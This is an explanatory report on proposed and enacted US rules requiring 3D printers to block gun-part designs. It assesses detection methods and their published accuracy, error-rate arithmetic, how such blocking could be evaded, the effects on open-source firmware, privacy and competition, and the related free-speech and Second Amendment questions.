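Some prosecutors are asking manufacturers to add blocking technology without waiting for the laws. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) reported in July that Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a non-partisan national group, had written to the three companies. The group urged them to include the technology in every 3D printer they sell in the United States, and asked for a meeting. If the companies agreed, buyers in states without such a law would also get printers with blocking technology.

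The central banks had also relied on a request, but they could give manufacturers a finished detector for free. In the passages Fabbaloo quotes, the prosecutors offered no detector and asked the companies to adopt minimum standards "consistent with New York's landmark legislation". New York had not written any standards, so a company that wanted to comply would have had to write its own.

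## Can software tell a gun part from an ordinary part?

Software can recognise gun parts whose designs it already has on file, including altered copies, and in one small test it did so almost perfectly. No published test shows that it can recognise new designs, or that it blocks ordinary objects rarely enough to be used on every print job. Experts who seem to disagree about whether the technology works are often talking about different tasks.

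The simplest detectors compare files. More advanced ones compare shapes, learn from examples, or work out the shape from the instructions the printer receives.

### Exact copies

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. A detector can keep a table of codes for known gun files and refuse any file whose code is in it. At 32 bytes per code, a table for 2,000 designs would take up only 64 kilobytes. Two different files almost never share a code, so false positives are practically impossible.

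Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, considers hashing the most logical method for a printer with little processing power. But he explains that even a small change that doesn't affect how the part works gives the file a new code, so the detector no longer recognises it. This can happen even when no one is trying to hide the part, for example when someone saves the file again in a different program.

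The number of designs in circulation makes this worse. Veilleux-Lepage (2024), in *Blocking the Blueprint*, cites a study that found more than 2,100 plans for printed guns between 2021 and 2023. Many were "remixes", existing designs with slight changes, and a hash table would need a separate entry for each remix.

### Similar shapes

A detector that compares shapes can recognise a modified design without having that exact file. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* says that under New York's scheme, the printer refuses a design that is "sufficiently similar" to a known part. The statute doesn't specify a method, but any detector that compares shapes needs a way to measure similarity and a threshold for refusing.

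One way to measure it is the D2 shape distribution, which Pham, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-3D Weapon Model Detection for Safe 3D Printing*, used for weapons. The program works as follows:

1. It picks two random points on the object's surface and measures the straight-line distance between them.
2. It repeats this many times. Pham and colleagues used 1,048,576 pairs of points.
3. It divides the range from the shortest to the longest distance into equal intervals, called bins. Pham and colleagues used 1,024.
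4. It records the share of the distances that falls into each bin.

The result is a list of numbers that describes the shape. A thin rod gives mostly short distances, while a ball gives mostly long ones. Turning or moving the object doesn't change the list.

To compare a file with a part in the library, the program can add up the differences between the two lists:

*D* = Σ |*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ|,

where *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the shares in bin *t*. The table shows an invented example with only four bins.

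| Object | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun part in the library | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Altered copy of that part | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Shelf bracket | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| New part with the same function | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Vase | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the detector refuses the altered copy and clears the bracket. With 0.20, it refuses the bracket too. It catches the new gun part only at a threshold of 0.44 or higher, where it still refuses the bracket. No threshold classifies all the objects correctly, because the bracket looks more like the library part than the new gun part does.

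The D2 distribution also ignores size, because the program fits the bins to each object's own range of distances. A keyring charm in the shape of a pistol frame therefore gets the same list of numbers as the frame. A detector could check the dimensions separately, but the library would need to record which sizes matter for each part.

Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* uses a more refined measure, based on how the surface would vibrate if someone struck it like a bell. Mathematically, these vibrations are the solutions of

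Δ*φ* = −*λφ*,

where *φ* is a pattern of vibration over the surface, Δ is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which measures how the pattern curves from point to point, and each permitted value of *λ* corresponds to one overtone. Doubling the object's size divides every *λ* by four, so the ratios between them stay the same. The overtones depend on the surface itself, so it makes almost no difference how a design program has divided it into triangles.

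### Learning from examples

Comparing shapes works only if the library contains something close to the part. A trained classifier can in principle recognize a part without a close match. Programmers give it many examples with labels such as "gun" and "not gun", and training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. In *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report, Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compares the idea to a phone app that identifies trees or flowers from a photo. Such an app can name an oak tree that nobody has photographed before. Veilleux-Lepage recommends machine learning because a fixed list of designs cannot keep up with new ones.

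Pham and colleagues trained a neural network on D2 distributions, using 80% of their 3D models for training and the rest for testing. According to the results on the publisher's page, accuracy on the test models rose from 30% with a dataset of 100 models to 80.5% with 1,000 and 99.72% with 4,000. The paper's main figure of 98.03% is an average of the training and test results.

High accuracy in this test does not mean the network would work well in a printer. The paper gives firearms and knives as its test classes and reports no false-positive rate for ordinary objects. It covers only whole weapons and leaves gun components to future work, although the New York law lists components in the most detail. The paper compares its result with 62% to 76% for older shape-matching methods, but those methods were tested on objects such as chairs, mugs and cars, so the comparison is weak.

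Other researchers convert 3D models into flat pictures and sort them with image-classification networks. Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, made 61,340 small pictures of 30 objects from the design-sharing site Thingiverse, showing them from different angles. Their network sorted the pictures into ten classes with 98.16% accuracy. However, the researchers had first removed the pictures they could not recognise themselves, whereas a detector in use would have to judge whatever it received.

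The labels in this dataset are also questionable. The "pistol" class, which the researchers counted as guns, includes a "Beretta prop gun". According to Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection*, Thingiverse has long banned designs for functional firearms but welcomes props, airsoft models and toy replicas, so many of the dataset's "guns" probably could not fire. Pham and colleagues also collected models from Thingiverse. A network trained on such examples learns what guns look like but not whether they work.

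Thirty objects is also a tiny sample. *Srch3D*, a project on searching for 3D designs, built its general classifier from 298,056 files in 44 categories. No public collection of gun parts is nearly that large, partly because sharing the files may be illegal.

### The Columbia test

The most careful published test seems to be one by Columbia University's Geometry and the City Lab. The researchers compared four detectors on 28 conversion devices for Glock pistols and on ordinary models, including scans of everyday objects and mechanical parts. They altered the device files in ways that kept the devices printable, which produced about 9,200 shapes. They then tested the detectors on about 4,000 of these shapes and 1,000 ordinary ones, none of which had been used in training.

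| Detector | What it compares | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashing | Exact file | 0.50 | 1 ms |
| Geometric signature | Overtones of the surface | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| 3D classifier | Sample of points on the surface | 0.9938 | 46 ms |
| 2D classifier | Pictures from many angles | 0.9989 | 119 ms |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen device a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary object. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Hashing scored 0.5 because it recognises only exact copies. The geometric signature missed 2 of the roughly 4,000 device shapes and refused none of the 1,000 ordinary ones.

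The geometric signature recognised almost every altered copy, so Weinberg was too pessimistic about these devices. He considers matching by geometry as fragile as matching by hash, because small changes alter both. The researchers do agree with him about new designs. Their detectors recognise known devices and disguised versions of them, but a device that is not in the catalogue "will go undetected". They think catching it would need a method that works out whether a shape could function as a device.

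The 4,000 device shapes also have limited variety because they all come from the same 28 designs. The test measures how well a detector recognises altered copies of those designs, and it covers no frames, receivers or other gun parts. The researchers expect similar results for other parts once they add the data, but they have not tested this.

Finding no false positives among 1,000 ordinary models does not rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 0.3%. If a detector wrongly refuses a share *f* of ordinary models, the chance that it refuses none of 1,000 is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 5% for *f* = 0.3%. The researchers consider a rate below 0.01% necessary for real use. To show that a detector meets this target, they would need to test about 30,000 ordinary models without a false positive. They acknowledge that they need datasets 10 to 100 times larger. They say they already have the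 data and lack only computing resources, and they have "no doubt" that they can reach the target, but they have not yet shown this.

A high AUC does not guarantee a low false-positive rate either. Suppose one ordinary object in 1,000 scores higher than every gun part, and the rest score lower than any of them. The AUC is then 0.999, slightly better than that of Columbia's 2D classifier. But any threshold that catches a gun part also blocks that one object in 1,000, so the false-positive rate is at least ten times the target.

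The choice of ordinary objects matters too. Rory Mir of the EFF told the Associated Press that some harmless pipes might look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a conversion device. If the 1,000 ordinary models included few such objects, the absence of false positives is weak evidence that the software would let people print them.

### Reading the printer's instructions

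A detector inside the printer usually has to reconstruct the object from G-code. In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this by plotting the starting point of each printing movement as a white dot on a black background. They drew the object this way from three perpendicular directions and gave the pictures to a neural network.

The researchers used 22 models in ten classes, including pistols, revolvers, gun parts, toy guns, cups and horses. They rotated and mirrored the models to produce 62,200 images. The network classified 92.1% of the test images correctly when given one view of the object, and 93.6% when given all three.

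The researchers split the images at random into training and test sets, so the test images show the same 22 objects as the training images, in different positions. The network may have learned to recognise those particular objects. The accuracy figure also combines harmless and harmful mistakes. Confusing a pistol with a revolver is harmless because a printer would refuse both, but mistaking a cup for a pistol would stop a lawful job. The paper does not give a separate rate for mistakes that would stop lawful jobs.

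The same object produces different G-code if the user prints it in another position or with thinner layers, so a detector cannot rely on comparing G-code line by line with a library of known files. In the C3PO data, the prints in the gun-part class have between 155 and 746 layers. A detector therefore has to rebuild the shape first, and the researchers note that it must store a complete G-code file, which is usually huge.

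To avoid this, they also tried a detector that uses camera pictures of the object as the printer builds it. They simulated the pictures, taking one after every five layers, and let the network stop the job once its confidence in an answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it gave an answer after about 40 pictures and was right about 45% of the time. With a threshold of 0.7, it was right 78.4% of the time but needed about 71 pictures. A whole print took about 100 pictures on average, so the printer would have built most of the object by then.

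A camera alone could not meet the new laws' requirement, however accurate it became. Both states define blocking technology as something that stops the printer from starting a job until a detector has checked the file. A camera could only provide a second check on files the detector had already cleared.

### Products on sale

Several companies say they already have working detectors. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops geometric search, told the Associated Press that the technology is "mature" and "ready to be applied to this problem". Physna sells such technology, and the AP article includes no test results.

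Print&Go, a small Spanish company, makes the broadest claims, for its product 3D GUN'T. According to 3DPrint.com's *Daring AM*, the software compares each file with a database of gun components, uses artificial intelligence to recognise new or modified designs, and monitors the print with a camera. It also includes printer firmware that, the company says, blocks prohibited jobs even offline. The article gives no error rates, the company does not seem to have published any, and no independent trial of the product has turned up.

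In March 2025 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, nevertheless cited 3D GUN'T in a letter asking the Chinese manufacturer Creality to add detection to its printers. The printer-management company 3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University in New Jersey have announced a project to identify gun parts from their "design signatures". They have described the project's aims but not its results.

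Thingiverse uses artificial intelligence to flag suspicious uploads, but a human reviewer decides whether to remove them. The reviewer can consider the description and the uploader's other designs, and correct false positives. A home printer that screens designs automatically has no human reviewer.

### Why a 1% error rate is too high

If gun parts are rare and a detector wrongly refuses 1% of lawful jobs, most of its refusals will be wrong, even if it catches every gun part. For example, if 100 of a million jobs were gun parts and the detector caught 95% of them, it would stop 95 gun parts and 9,999 lawful jobs.

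For half the refusals to be correct, the detector could refuse only 95 of the 999,900 lawful jobs. That is a false-positive rate of 0.0095%, or about 1 in 10,500. Even catching all 100 gun parts would raise the permissible rate only to about 1 in 10,000.

Columbia's target is almost the same: catch 99.9% of gun parts and wrongly refuse 0.01% of other jobs. A detector that met it exactly would stop about 100 gun parts and 100 lawful jobs. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which the test could not rule out, would stop about 3,000 lawful jobs.

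All this depends on the base rate, which nobody has measured. The Columbia page reports that New York City police seized more than 600 printed guns in 2022, up from about 100 in 2019, but there is no count of the city's print jobs to compare this with. The next table shows how the answer changes with the base rate if the detector catches 95% of gun parts.

| Gun parts per million jobs | Correct refusals if 1% of other jobs are refused | Correct refusals if 0.01% of other jobs are refused | False-positive rate at which half are correct |
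|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 1 in 105,000 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 49% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90% | 1 in 1,050 |

Gun parts would probably make up a smaller share of print jobs in a school than in a workshop that police already suspect, so a larger share of the same software's alerts would be false in the school.

The harm from wrong refusals depends on what happens after a refusal. Someone who prints 200 objects a year would get two wrong refusals a year at a rate of 1%, but only one in about 50 years at a rate of 1 in 10,500. Most owners would tolerate the lower rate, even if half of all refusals were wrong. The harm would be much more serious if the printer reported refusals to the police, because half the reports would be about innocent people.

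An average error rate also doesn't show who gets refused. A detector that mistakes one kind of pipe fitting for a gun part will do so every time, so a plumber who designs such fittings could have most of their work refused while other users never notice the detector.

### Why gun parts are harder than banknotes

Unlike banknotes, gun parts carry no marks for machines to find, and Veilleux-Lepage thinks that adding them to design files would probably not work.

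A counterfeit note also has to look like a genuine one, whereas a gun part only has to fit and work. Weinberg notes that there are many ways to design each part, and that a gun's safety switch can look much like a switch for a door. He writes that even expensive engineering software, which can predict where a part will be under stress, cannot determine whether a spring is for a door, a shock absorber or a catapult.

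A part's function also depends on things that are missing from the file. An STL model file does not record the material, and the same shape may be stronger in a tough plastic than in a soft one. Most printed guns also need other parts. According to Everytown, the most common kind in the United States combines a printed receiver with the remaining parts from a kit. The printed piece cannot fire alone, so the detector has to classify it by what someone might later attach to it.

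The legal definitions add to the difficulty because they depend partly on the purpose people had in mind for an object. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the state's definition of a firearm as a device "designed to be used as a weapon" that expels a projectile through a barrel by combustion. The June draft also covered parts "designed and intended for use" in converting a gun into a machine gun. A detector has only the shape, so it can at best recognise objects that usually have the prohibited purpose.

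Conversion devices may be the easiest gun parts for software to detect, because they are small, they have to fit a particular pistol, and few harmless objects need exactly the same shape. Columbia's good results for them may therefore not carry over to frames and receivers, which come in many more shapes.

### Catching the common files

Supporters of blocking technology reply that a detector does not have to catch everything. Veilleux-Lepage admits that no technical measure is a complete solution, but argues that these measures would partly restore the difficulty of making a gun, which 3D printing has greatly reduced. Everytown told the committee that the technology to identify and block gun files already exists, and presents the bill partly as a way to stop teenagers tempted to print guns at home. A library of known designs should stop someone who downloads a popular file and presses "print".

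The All3DP opinion article *Lawmakers vs Logic* concedes that detecting gun parts is probably possible, but calls it imperfect, possible to bypass and ultimately ineffective. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supports the legislation in both states even though "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere, and considers the laws mainly a political statement.

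Decker's objection is about determined criminals, while Everytown's reply is about people who would give up at the first refusal. They disagree about how many would-be gunmakers belong to each group. The banknote evidence partly supports Everytown, since the experts who studied counterfeiting thought detectors deterred hobbyists. But a counterfeiter who wants a faithful copy has to scan a marked note, whereas someone who wants a printed gun can choose among thousands of designs.

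The share of gun parts that a detector would actually stop is the product of three numbers:

*d* = *k* × *r* × *u*,

where *k* is the share of attempted gun prints that use a known design or a close copy, *r* is the share of these that the detector recognises, and *u* is the share of jobs that pass through a detector at all. Columbia's test measures only *r*, which was about 99.95% for the geometric signature. If *k* were 60% and *u* were 80%, the detector would stop about 48% of gun prints. Both percentages are invented, because nobody has published measurements of them.

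The supporters' argument is strongest if most people print a few popular designs, since *k* would then be high even with a small library. It is weaker if new designs spread quickly. If all 2,100 designs in the study that Veilleux-Lepage cites were new in those three years, the library's maintainers would have had to add about two a day.

### In the slicer or in the firmware

California's June draft allowed the detector to be in the slicer (an "integrated pre-print software design") or in the printer itself (a "firmware design"). The final law mentions neither design, but anyone writing a standard will still have to choose one or allow both.

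Columbia's researchers tested their detectors at the slicer stage, where the complete model is available, and they call this stage the easiest. Slicers usually run on ordinary computers, where the geometric signature took about a tenth of a second per file. The slicer's maker can also update the library along with the program.

A detector in the slicer works only if the printer refuses G-code from other programs, and the June draft would have required vendors to demonstrate this. The draft also mentioned "handshake authentication" for designs compatible with open-source software, which presumably means that the printer and slicer exchange codes before a job starts to confirm that the slicer is approved.

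A firmware detector works with any slicer, but the published evidence that software can recognise gun parts from G-code comes mainly from C3PO's 22 models. Weinberg argues that printers lack the processing power for this analysis, and that adding it would change the economics of cheap machines. The Columbia researchers ran their timing tests on a laptop, so the results don't show whether a printer could do the analysis.

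The firmware could send the file to a server for checking, but many desktop printers have no internet connection by default, and some workplaces cannot allow one. Mir adds that sending designs to an online service would put people's private and commercial work at risk. Without a connection, the library in the printer goes out of date.

Veilleux-Lepage considers firmware harder to tamper with than ordinary software because it is part of the device. That is reasonable for office copiers, but many 3D printers let their owners replace the firmware.

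A slicer detector is likely to recognise a larger share of gun parts (a higher *r*), but a firmware detector is likely to check a larger share of print jobs (a higher *u*). If a slicer detector recognised 99% of known designs but checked only 70% of jobs, it would stop about 69% of prints of those designs. A firmware detector that recognised 80% and checked 90% of jobs would stop 72%, slightly more despite being less accurate. The June draft would have allowed other detector designs only if they were at least as effective and as hard to defeat as these two. To apply that rule, the state would have had to measure both a detector's accuracy and the share of jobs that reach it.

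## Who controls the printer, and who bears the cost of refusal?

Even a detector that recognised every gun part would stop only the print jobs that reached it. Owners can change the design, change the software or use a printer without a blocker, and the last takes no technical skill. In the first years of a ban, a blocker would therefore mainly stop people who buy a new printer and use it unmodified. Much of the burden would fall on owners who never print a gun, because the obvious ways to make a blocker harder to avoid also give manufacturers more control over the printer.

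### Printers already in use

Neither state's ban stops people from using a printer they already own. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports an estimate by Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing that the number of printers worldwide grew from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. There seem to be no reliable public figures for New York or California alone, or for the leading makers' market shares. The prosecutors' letter went to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, but that does not show how much of the market they supply.

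Decker's estimate implies average growth of nearly 40% a year. Printers sold before the bans start will lack blockers unless their makers install them voluntarily. Even if growth slowed to 10% a year, there would be about 4 million printers worldwide by mid-2029, when New York's ban could start.

How long these machines would matter depends on how quickly owners replace them. Suppose that owners scrap a fraction *q* of their printers each year, that the total number in use grows by a fraction *g*, and that every printer sold after the ban has a blocker. After *t* years, the share of printers without one is

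((1 − *q*) / (1 + *g*))ᵗ.

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that owners scrap 15% of their printers each year.

| Years after the ban starts | No growth | 10% growth a year | 39% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 77% | 61% |
| 3 | 61% | 46% | 23% |
| 5 | 44% | 28% | 9% |
| 10 | 20% | 8% | 1% |

With 10% growth, more than a quarter of printers would still lack a blocker after five years. Those printers could account for a larger share of gun prints, since someone who plans to print a gun has a reason to look for an old machine. New York's ban also covers second-hand sales, which would make old printers harder to buy lawfully there. The EFF objects that limits on resale turn working printers into waste, because older models that cannot comply can no longer be sold.

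### Open firmware and home-built printers

Banknote detection spread through closed printer drivers, which most people never alter. Many desktop 3D printers, however, run Marlin or Klipper, open-source firmware that anyone may copy, change and install. Owners replace firmware for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a machine useful after its maker stops supporting it.

While the law was still a bill, Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* warned that it would apply to the firmware projects Marlin and Klipper and to RepRap, a project for self-built printers, whose volunteer maintainers lack the resources to comply. The enacted ban applies to selling and delivering printers, so a volunteer who only publishes code does not seem to break it. The burden falls on companies that ship printers with Marlin, because they would have to add a detector or switch to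 other firmware.

The buyer could still install the ordinary version of Marlin afterwards. Neither blocking rule makes that a crime, since California dropped its proposed offence of disabling the blocker. Manufacturers could prevent the change by building printers that accept only firmware they have approved. *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers*, an article on the trade site Fabbaloo, predicts that community development would then effectively end, leaving the technology to a few large companies.

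Some people build their own printers, and EFF points out that anyone hoping to print guns illegally could do the same with widely available equipment. A kit of motors, rails and circuit boards might not count as a "three-dimensional printer" under New York's definition. If it does, the seller must include a blocker, but the buyer still decides how to assemble the machine. Regulators could settle whether the definition covers kits, but they could do little about parts that are also used in other machines.

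### State lines and factories

New York's bill originally required sellers to hand over every printer and computer-controlled mill in person. EFF opposed this because it would have made the machines hard to get in rural areas, and the legislature dropped it. Online sellers can therefore still ship printers to New York, but the ban will apply to what they deliver. A New Yorker could also buy a printer without a blocker in a neighbouring state and drive it home. The California Rifle & Pistol Association told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that criminals would get printers this way.

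The EFF's own forecast suggests this gap might close. It expects manufacturers to build one version to New York's standard and sell it everywhere, because they rarely make a product for a single state. Syracuse Law Review also expects the two states' combined market to push manufacturers towards a common design. Buying a new printer across the state line would then no longer avoid the blocker, but buyers in other states would get one their own legislatures never required.

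Carmakers, aerospace companies and medical manufacturers use mills that often cost tens of thousands of dollars, and New York's rule covers these machines. California's final law leaves out mills, but the trade article *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) notes that its definition of a printer does not clearly separate desktop models from industrial ones. The state could exempt more types later.

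Broad exemptions would spare businesses from having legitimate prints refused, but every exempt printer could still be used to make gun parts. The exemptions could also be unfair to small users. EFF argues that no clear line separates consumer from commercial printers, since studios, workshops and amateurs often buy the same models. It expects manufacturers to charge businesses more for unrestricted printers. Businesses that bought the ordinary version would have to submit their designs to the same checks as hobbyists.

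### The comparison with digital rights management

Bruce Schneier, the security expert who praised banknote detection in 2004, thinks that blocking gun parts will not work. *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) accepts the policy goal but compares the method with digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts copying of films, music and e-books. He writes that both involve "trying to prevent general-purpose computers from doing specific things".

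A general-purpose computer runs whatever program its owner installs. A company that sells an encrypted film must also give the buyer's computer the key, or the buyer could not watch it. Only software on that computer then prevents copying. Someone with enough skill can defeat that software and publish the result for people with no skill. EFF expects that skilled users would likewise find a way round a printer's detector, and that anyone able to print a gun today could follow their instructions.

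The comparison with copy protection on films is closer for replaced firmware than for altered gun files. Once someone removes the protection from a film, the copy plays anywhere from then on. An altered gun file still has to pass the detector each time someone prints it, so the library's maintainers can add the file and block later prints, as long as printers or slicers receive the update. But an owner who has replaced the firmware never needs to pass the detector again.

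DRM's weakness does not by itself prove that refusal is useless. Counterfeiters can also change their software, yet experts still thought that banknote detectors deterred hobbyists. Schneier's post does not explain why he judged banknote detection and gun-part blocking differently. The most likely reasons are that a banknote is a much more specific design, as EFF notes, and that 3D printer owners have more control over their machines.

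### Approved software and private designs

The EFF also objects to what would happen if blocking worked. Its *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer* (2026) calls the proposals a gift for would-be monopolists. If the detector is in the slicer, the printer must accept only that slicer's files, which the EFF says requires cryptographic signing. The approved slicer checks the model, writes the G-code and adds a digital signature, a short code calculated from the file and a secret key. The printer can verify the signature but cannot create one. It refuses any file that came from another slicer or was changed after the check, because the signature is missing or wrong.

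This would bind the owner to the slicer the manufacturer chose. The EFF warns that the manufacturer could then make the printer work only with its own plastic, or leave owners with outdated software. If the company closed, the printer might stop working. Techdirt's *California’s 3D Printer Law Would Criminalize Open Source* (2026) compares this control with paper printers that stop scanning when they run out of ink. Small manufacturers would also have to develop or license a detector and keep it up to date, which is easier for a large company.

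Signing is a particular problem for open-source slicers. Their developers could include a detector, but they could not publish the secret key with the rest of the code, because anyone with the key could sign any file. California's legislature amended its bill to permit open-source tools with a compliant blocker, but EFF called the standards for them ambiguous and unrealistic.

Signing on a server would avoid this problem. The owner could use any slicer, which would send each job to the server for checking and signing. But the server would then receive every design. The EFF expects that checks built into the printer would also lead to cloud scanning, because printer processors are weak and G-code files are long. It cites a simple rectangular part whose G-code runs to 173,490 lines. A business that printed a prototype would have to trust the printer company not to leak the design.

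The check can run in the slicer instead of the cloud, since an ordinary computer is fast enough for detectors like Columbia's. Regulators could require checks to run on the owner's computer and forbid companies from keeping records. But EFF notes that New York's working group has no duty to include consumer safeguards or to work in public. It also fears that established manufacturers could dominate the group and write a standard that suits them.

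Every design has drawbacks. If owners can freely change the software, the check is easy to remove, but locked software ties them to a manufacturer. A server could check files from any slicer, but it would have access to private work. A standard can shift the burden from one group to another. Most owners will never try to print a gun, so who bears that burden matters more to them than the detector's accuracy.

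### From guns to other objects

Once printers compare files with a list of forbidden shapes, someone could add other shapes to the list. EFF's examples are a repair part that a company claims infringes its trademark and a model that some authority considers obscene. Syracuse Law Review adds protest symbols and the 3D-printed whistles that demonstrators used against US immigration officers, but notes that there are no current plans to go beyond firearms.

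Banknote detection gives this fear some support, since the mark that stops copiers from copying banknotes spread to cheques. A shape detector would be even easier to extend because it needs no mark, so blocking a trademarked car part would be technically as easy as blocking a pistol frame.

Both statutes define the detector's task in terms of firearms and gun parts, so a state would need new legislation to require it to detect anything else. But a manufacturer could extend the list voluntarily, perhaps after pressure from a copyright owner. Regulators could reduce this risk by limiting the detector to the official list, although they would have to inspect the software to check that it complied.

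### The case for an imperfect blocker

Supporters expect most would-be gunmakers to give up when a printer refuses. Syracuse Law Review describes this as a bet that inconvenience will deter them. It assumes that most owners leave their printer's software as it is, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many replace it.

Everytown stresses that teenagers are among those caught. Its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an 18-year-old running a gun-making operation in his Santa Rosa apartment, less than two years after police there arrested a 14-year-old for making a gun with a 3D printer. The Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) reports that San Diego police found printed guns in the home workshop of a 16-year-old whom it calls a would-be school shooter. These cases show that minors print guns,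 but not what they would have done if their printers had refused. Refusal may more easily discourage a teenager who has just downloaded a first file than one with a workshop, who has probably already solved several technical problems.

Many safety rules are worthwhile without being perfect. A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle can prevent poisonings even though it does not stop every child. It works partly because the parent who owns the bottle wants it to. A gun-part blocker would be similar in a home where a parent owns the 3D printer and a teenager uses it. But an adult who owns a printer and wants to make a gun has no reason to leave the blocker in place, so DRM is the better comparison in that case.

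California's legislature moved towards this more modest aim. An early version of its bill required technology that would effectively prevent a technically skilled user from evading the detector. The amended version required only that the technology "substantially reduce" the likelihood of foreseeable attempts. EFF saw this change as an admission that the technology would not work. It is also a normal way to write a safety rule, since no technology could meet a rule that demanded success against every expert. The final law specifies neither test, and the state can set performance standards only after ASTM International publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible.

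Phillip Torrone of Adafruit, a company that sells electronics to hobbyists, objects that nobody requires table saws to scan wood for weapon shapes. The usual reply is that using a saw takes skill, while a printer follows a downloaded file. San Diego County claims in its suit against the filament maker Polymaker that anyone with a 3D printer could produce a working gun in less than nine hours. The EFF says that printing a gun still takes technical know-how and that consumer printers are slow and prone to errors. A blocker would stop fewer people if the EFF is right, because fewer people can print guns and those who can are more likely to be able to get round it.

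People whose printers refuse may also turn to other sources. According to the Los Angeles Times, law enforcement officials say that ghost guns built from mail-order kits are far more common than printed ones. The federal government has tightened its rules on kits, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 2025. Besides the suit against Polymaker, California and San Francisco are suing Gatalog, an online library of gun designs. A blocker would do more if kits and files were hard to get, but its effect would also be harder to separate from the effects of the other restrictions.

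### Is code speech?

US courts have disagreed for more than 25 years about how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer code. The most relevant recent ruling is about sharing gun files rather than blocking them. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that the law restricted its speech.

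In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) held that code can count as speech but does not automatically. She rejected a comparison with sheet music because musicians use sheet music only for expression, while code can make a machine do something without communicating any idea. Courts must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything.

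The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because Defense Distributed's complaint listed types of file without explaining what they contained or how people used them, and the company had declined an opportunity to amend it. Everytown Law's headline, *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, is therefore too broad. Josh C's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* more accurately describes the ruling as being about what the company failed to show.

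The company asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision. Its lawyers argue that other appeals courts consider what code does only when deciding whether a restriction on it is justified. The timing matters because the challenger has to show that the code is speech, while the state has to justify restricting speech. The Sixth Circuit, for example, ruled in 2000 that source code, the form that people write and read, is protected, and that its practical function matters only at the justification stage. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the justices told New Jersey to respond, but this does not mean they will take the case.

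New York's criminal ban on distributing gun files resembles New Jersey's law and raises the same question. EFF says New York's exception for senders who trust the recipient does not clearly protect someone who only possesses a file and intends to share it. A journalist could therefore be at risk while holding a file that they could safely send.

Requiring printer manufacturers to include certain software could be compelled speech, in which the state forces someone to express something. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered this possible but noted that a detector's code is arguably functional, since it tells a printer what not to print. The owner's G-code is also an instruction to a machine. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, has held that communication with a computer alone is not protected speech.

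An artist might have a stronger case. A sculpture can be expressive even if the G-code that produces it is not, and a printer that mistook a lawful sculpture for a gun part would prevent that expression. The California Rifle & Pistol Association calls the requirement a prior restraint, a legal term for stopping speech before it happens. That claim would be more persuasive if printers often blocked lawful art and the state offered no way to correct the errors.

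### Is there a right to print a gun?

The Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Bruen*, if the amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Someone challenging the printer rules would therefore first have to show that the text covers making a gun at home.

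A federal judge in Delaware has given this view some support. Judge Maryellen Noreika ruled that the state's ban on unfinished frames and receivers violated the Second Amendment and that these parts are themselves "arms", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*. Delaware asked her to reconsider, arguing that the amendment does not protect making guns and that requiring serial numbers is only a minor burden. In the New Jersey case, the Third Circuit described the claimed right to make guns without major regulation as novel but did not decide whether it exists.

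The California committee thought its bill was constitutional because it regulated the sale of machines, not guns, and the Supreme Court has said that conditions on the commercial sale of arms are presumptively lawful. The committee also cited an appeals court decision that upheld federal registration and taxes for gun dealers and manufacturers. The gun association replied that the bill would effectively ban ordinary printers and raised serious concerns under *Bruen*. No court has heard either argument.

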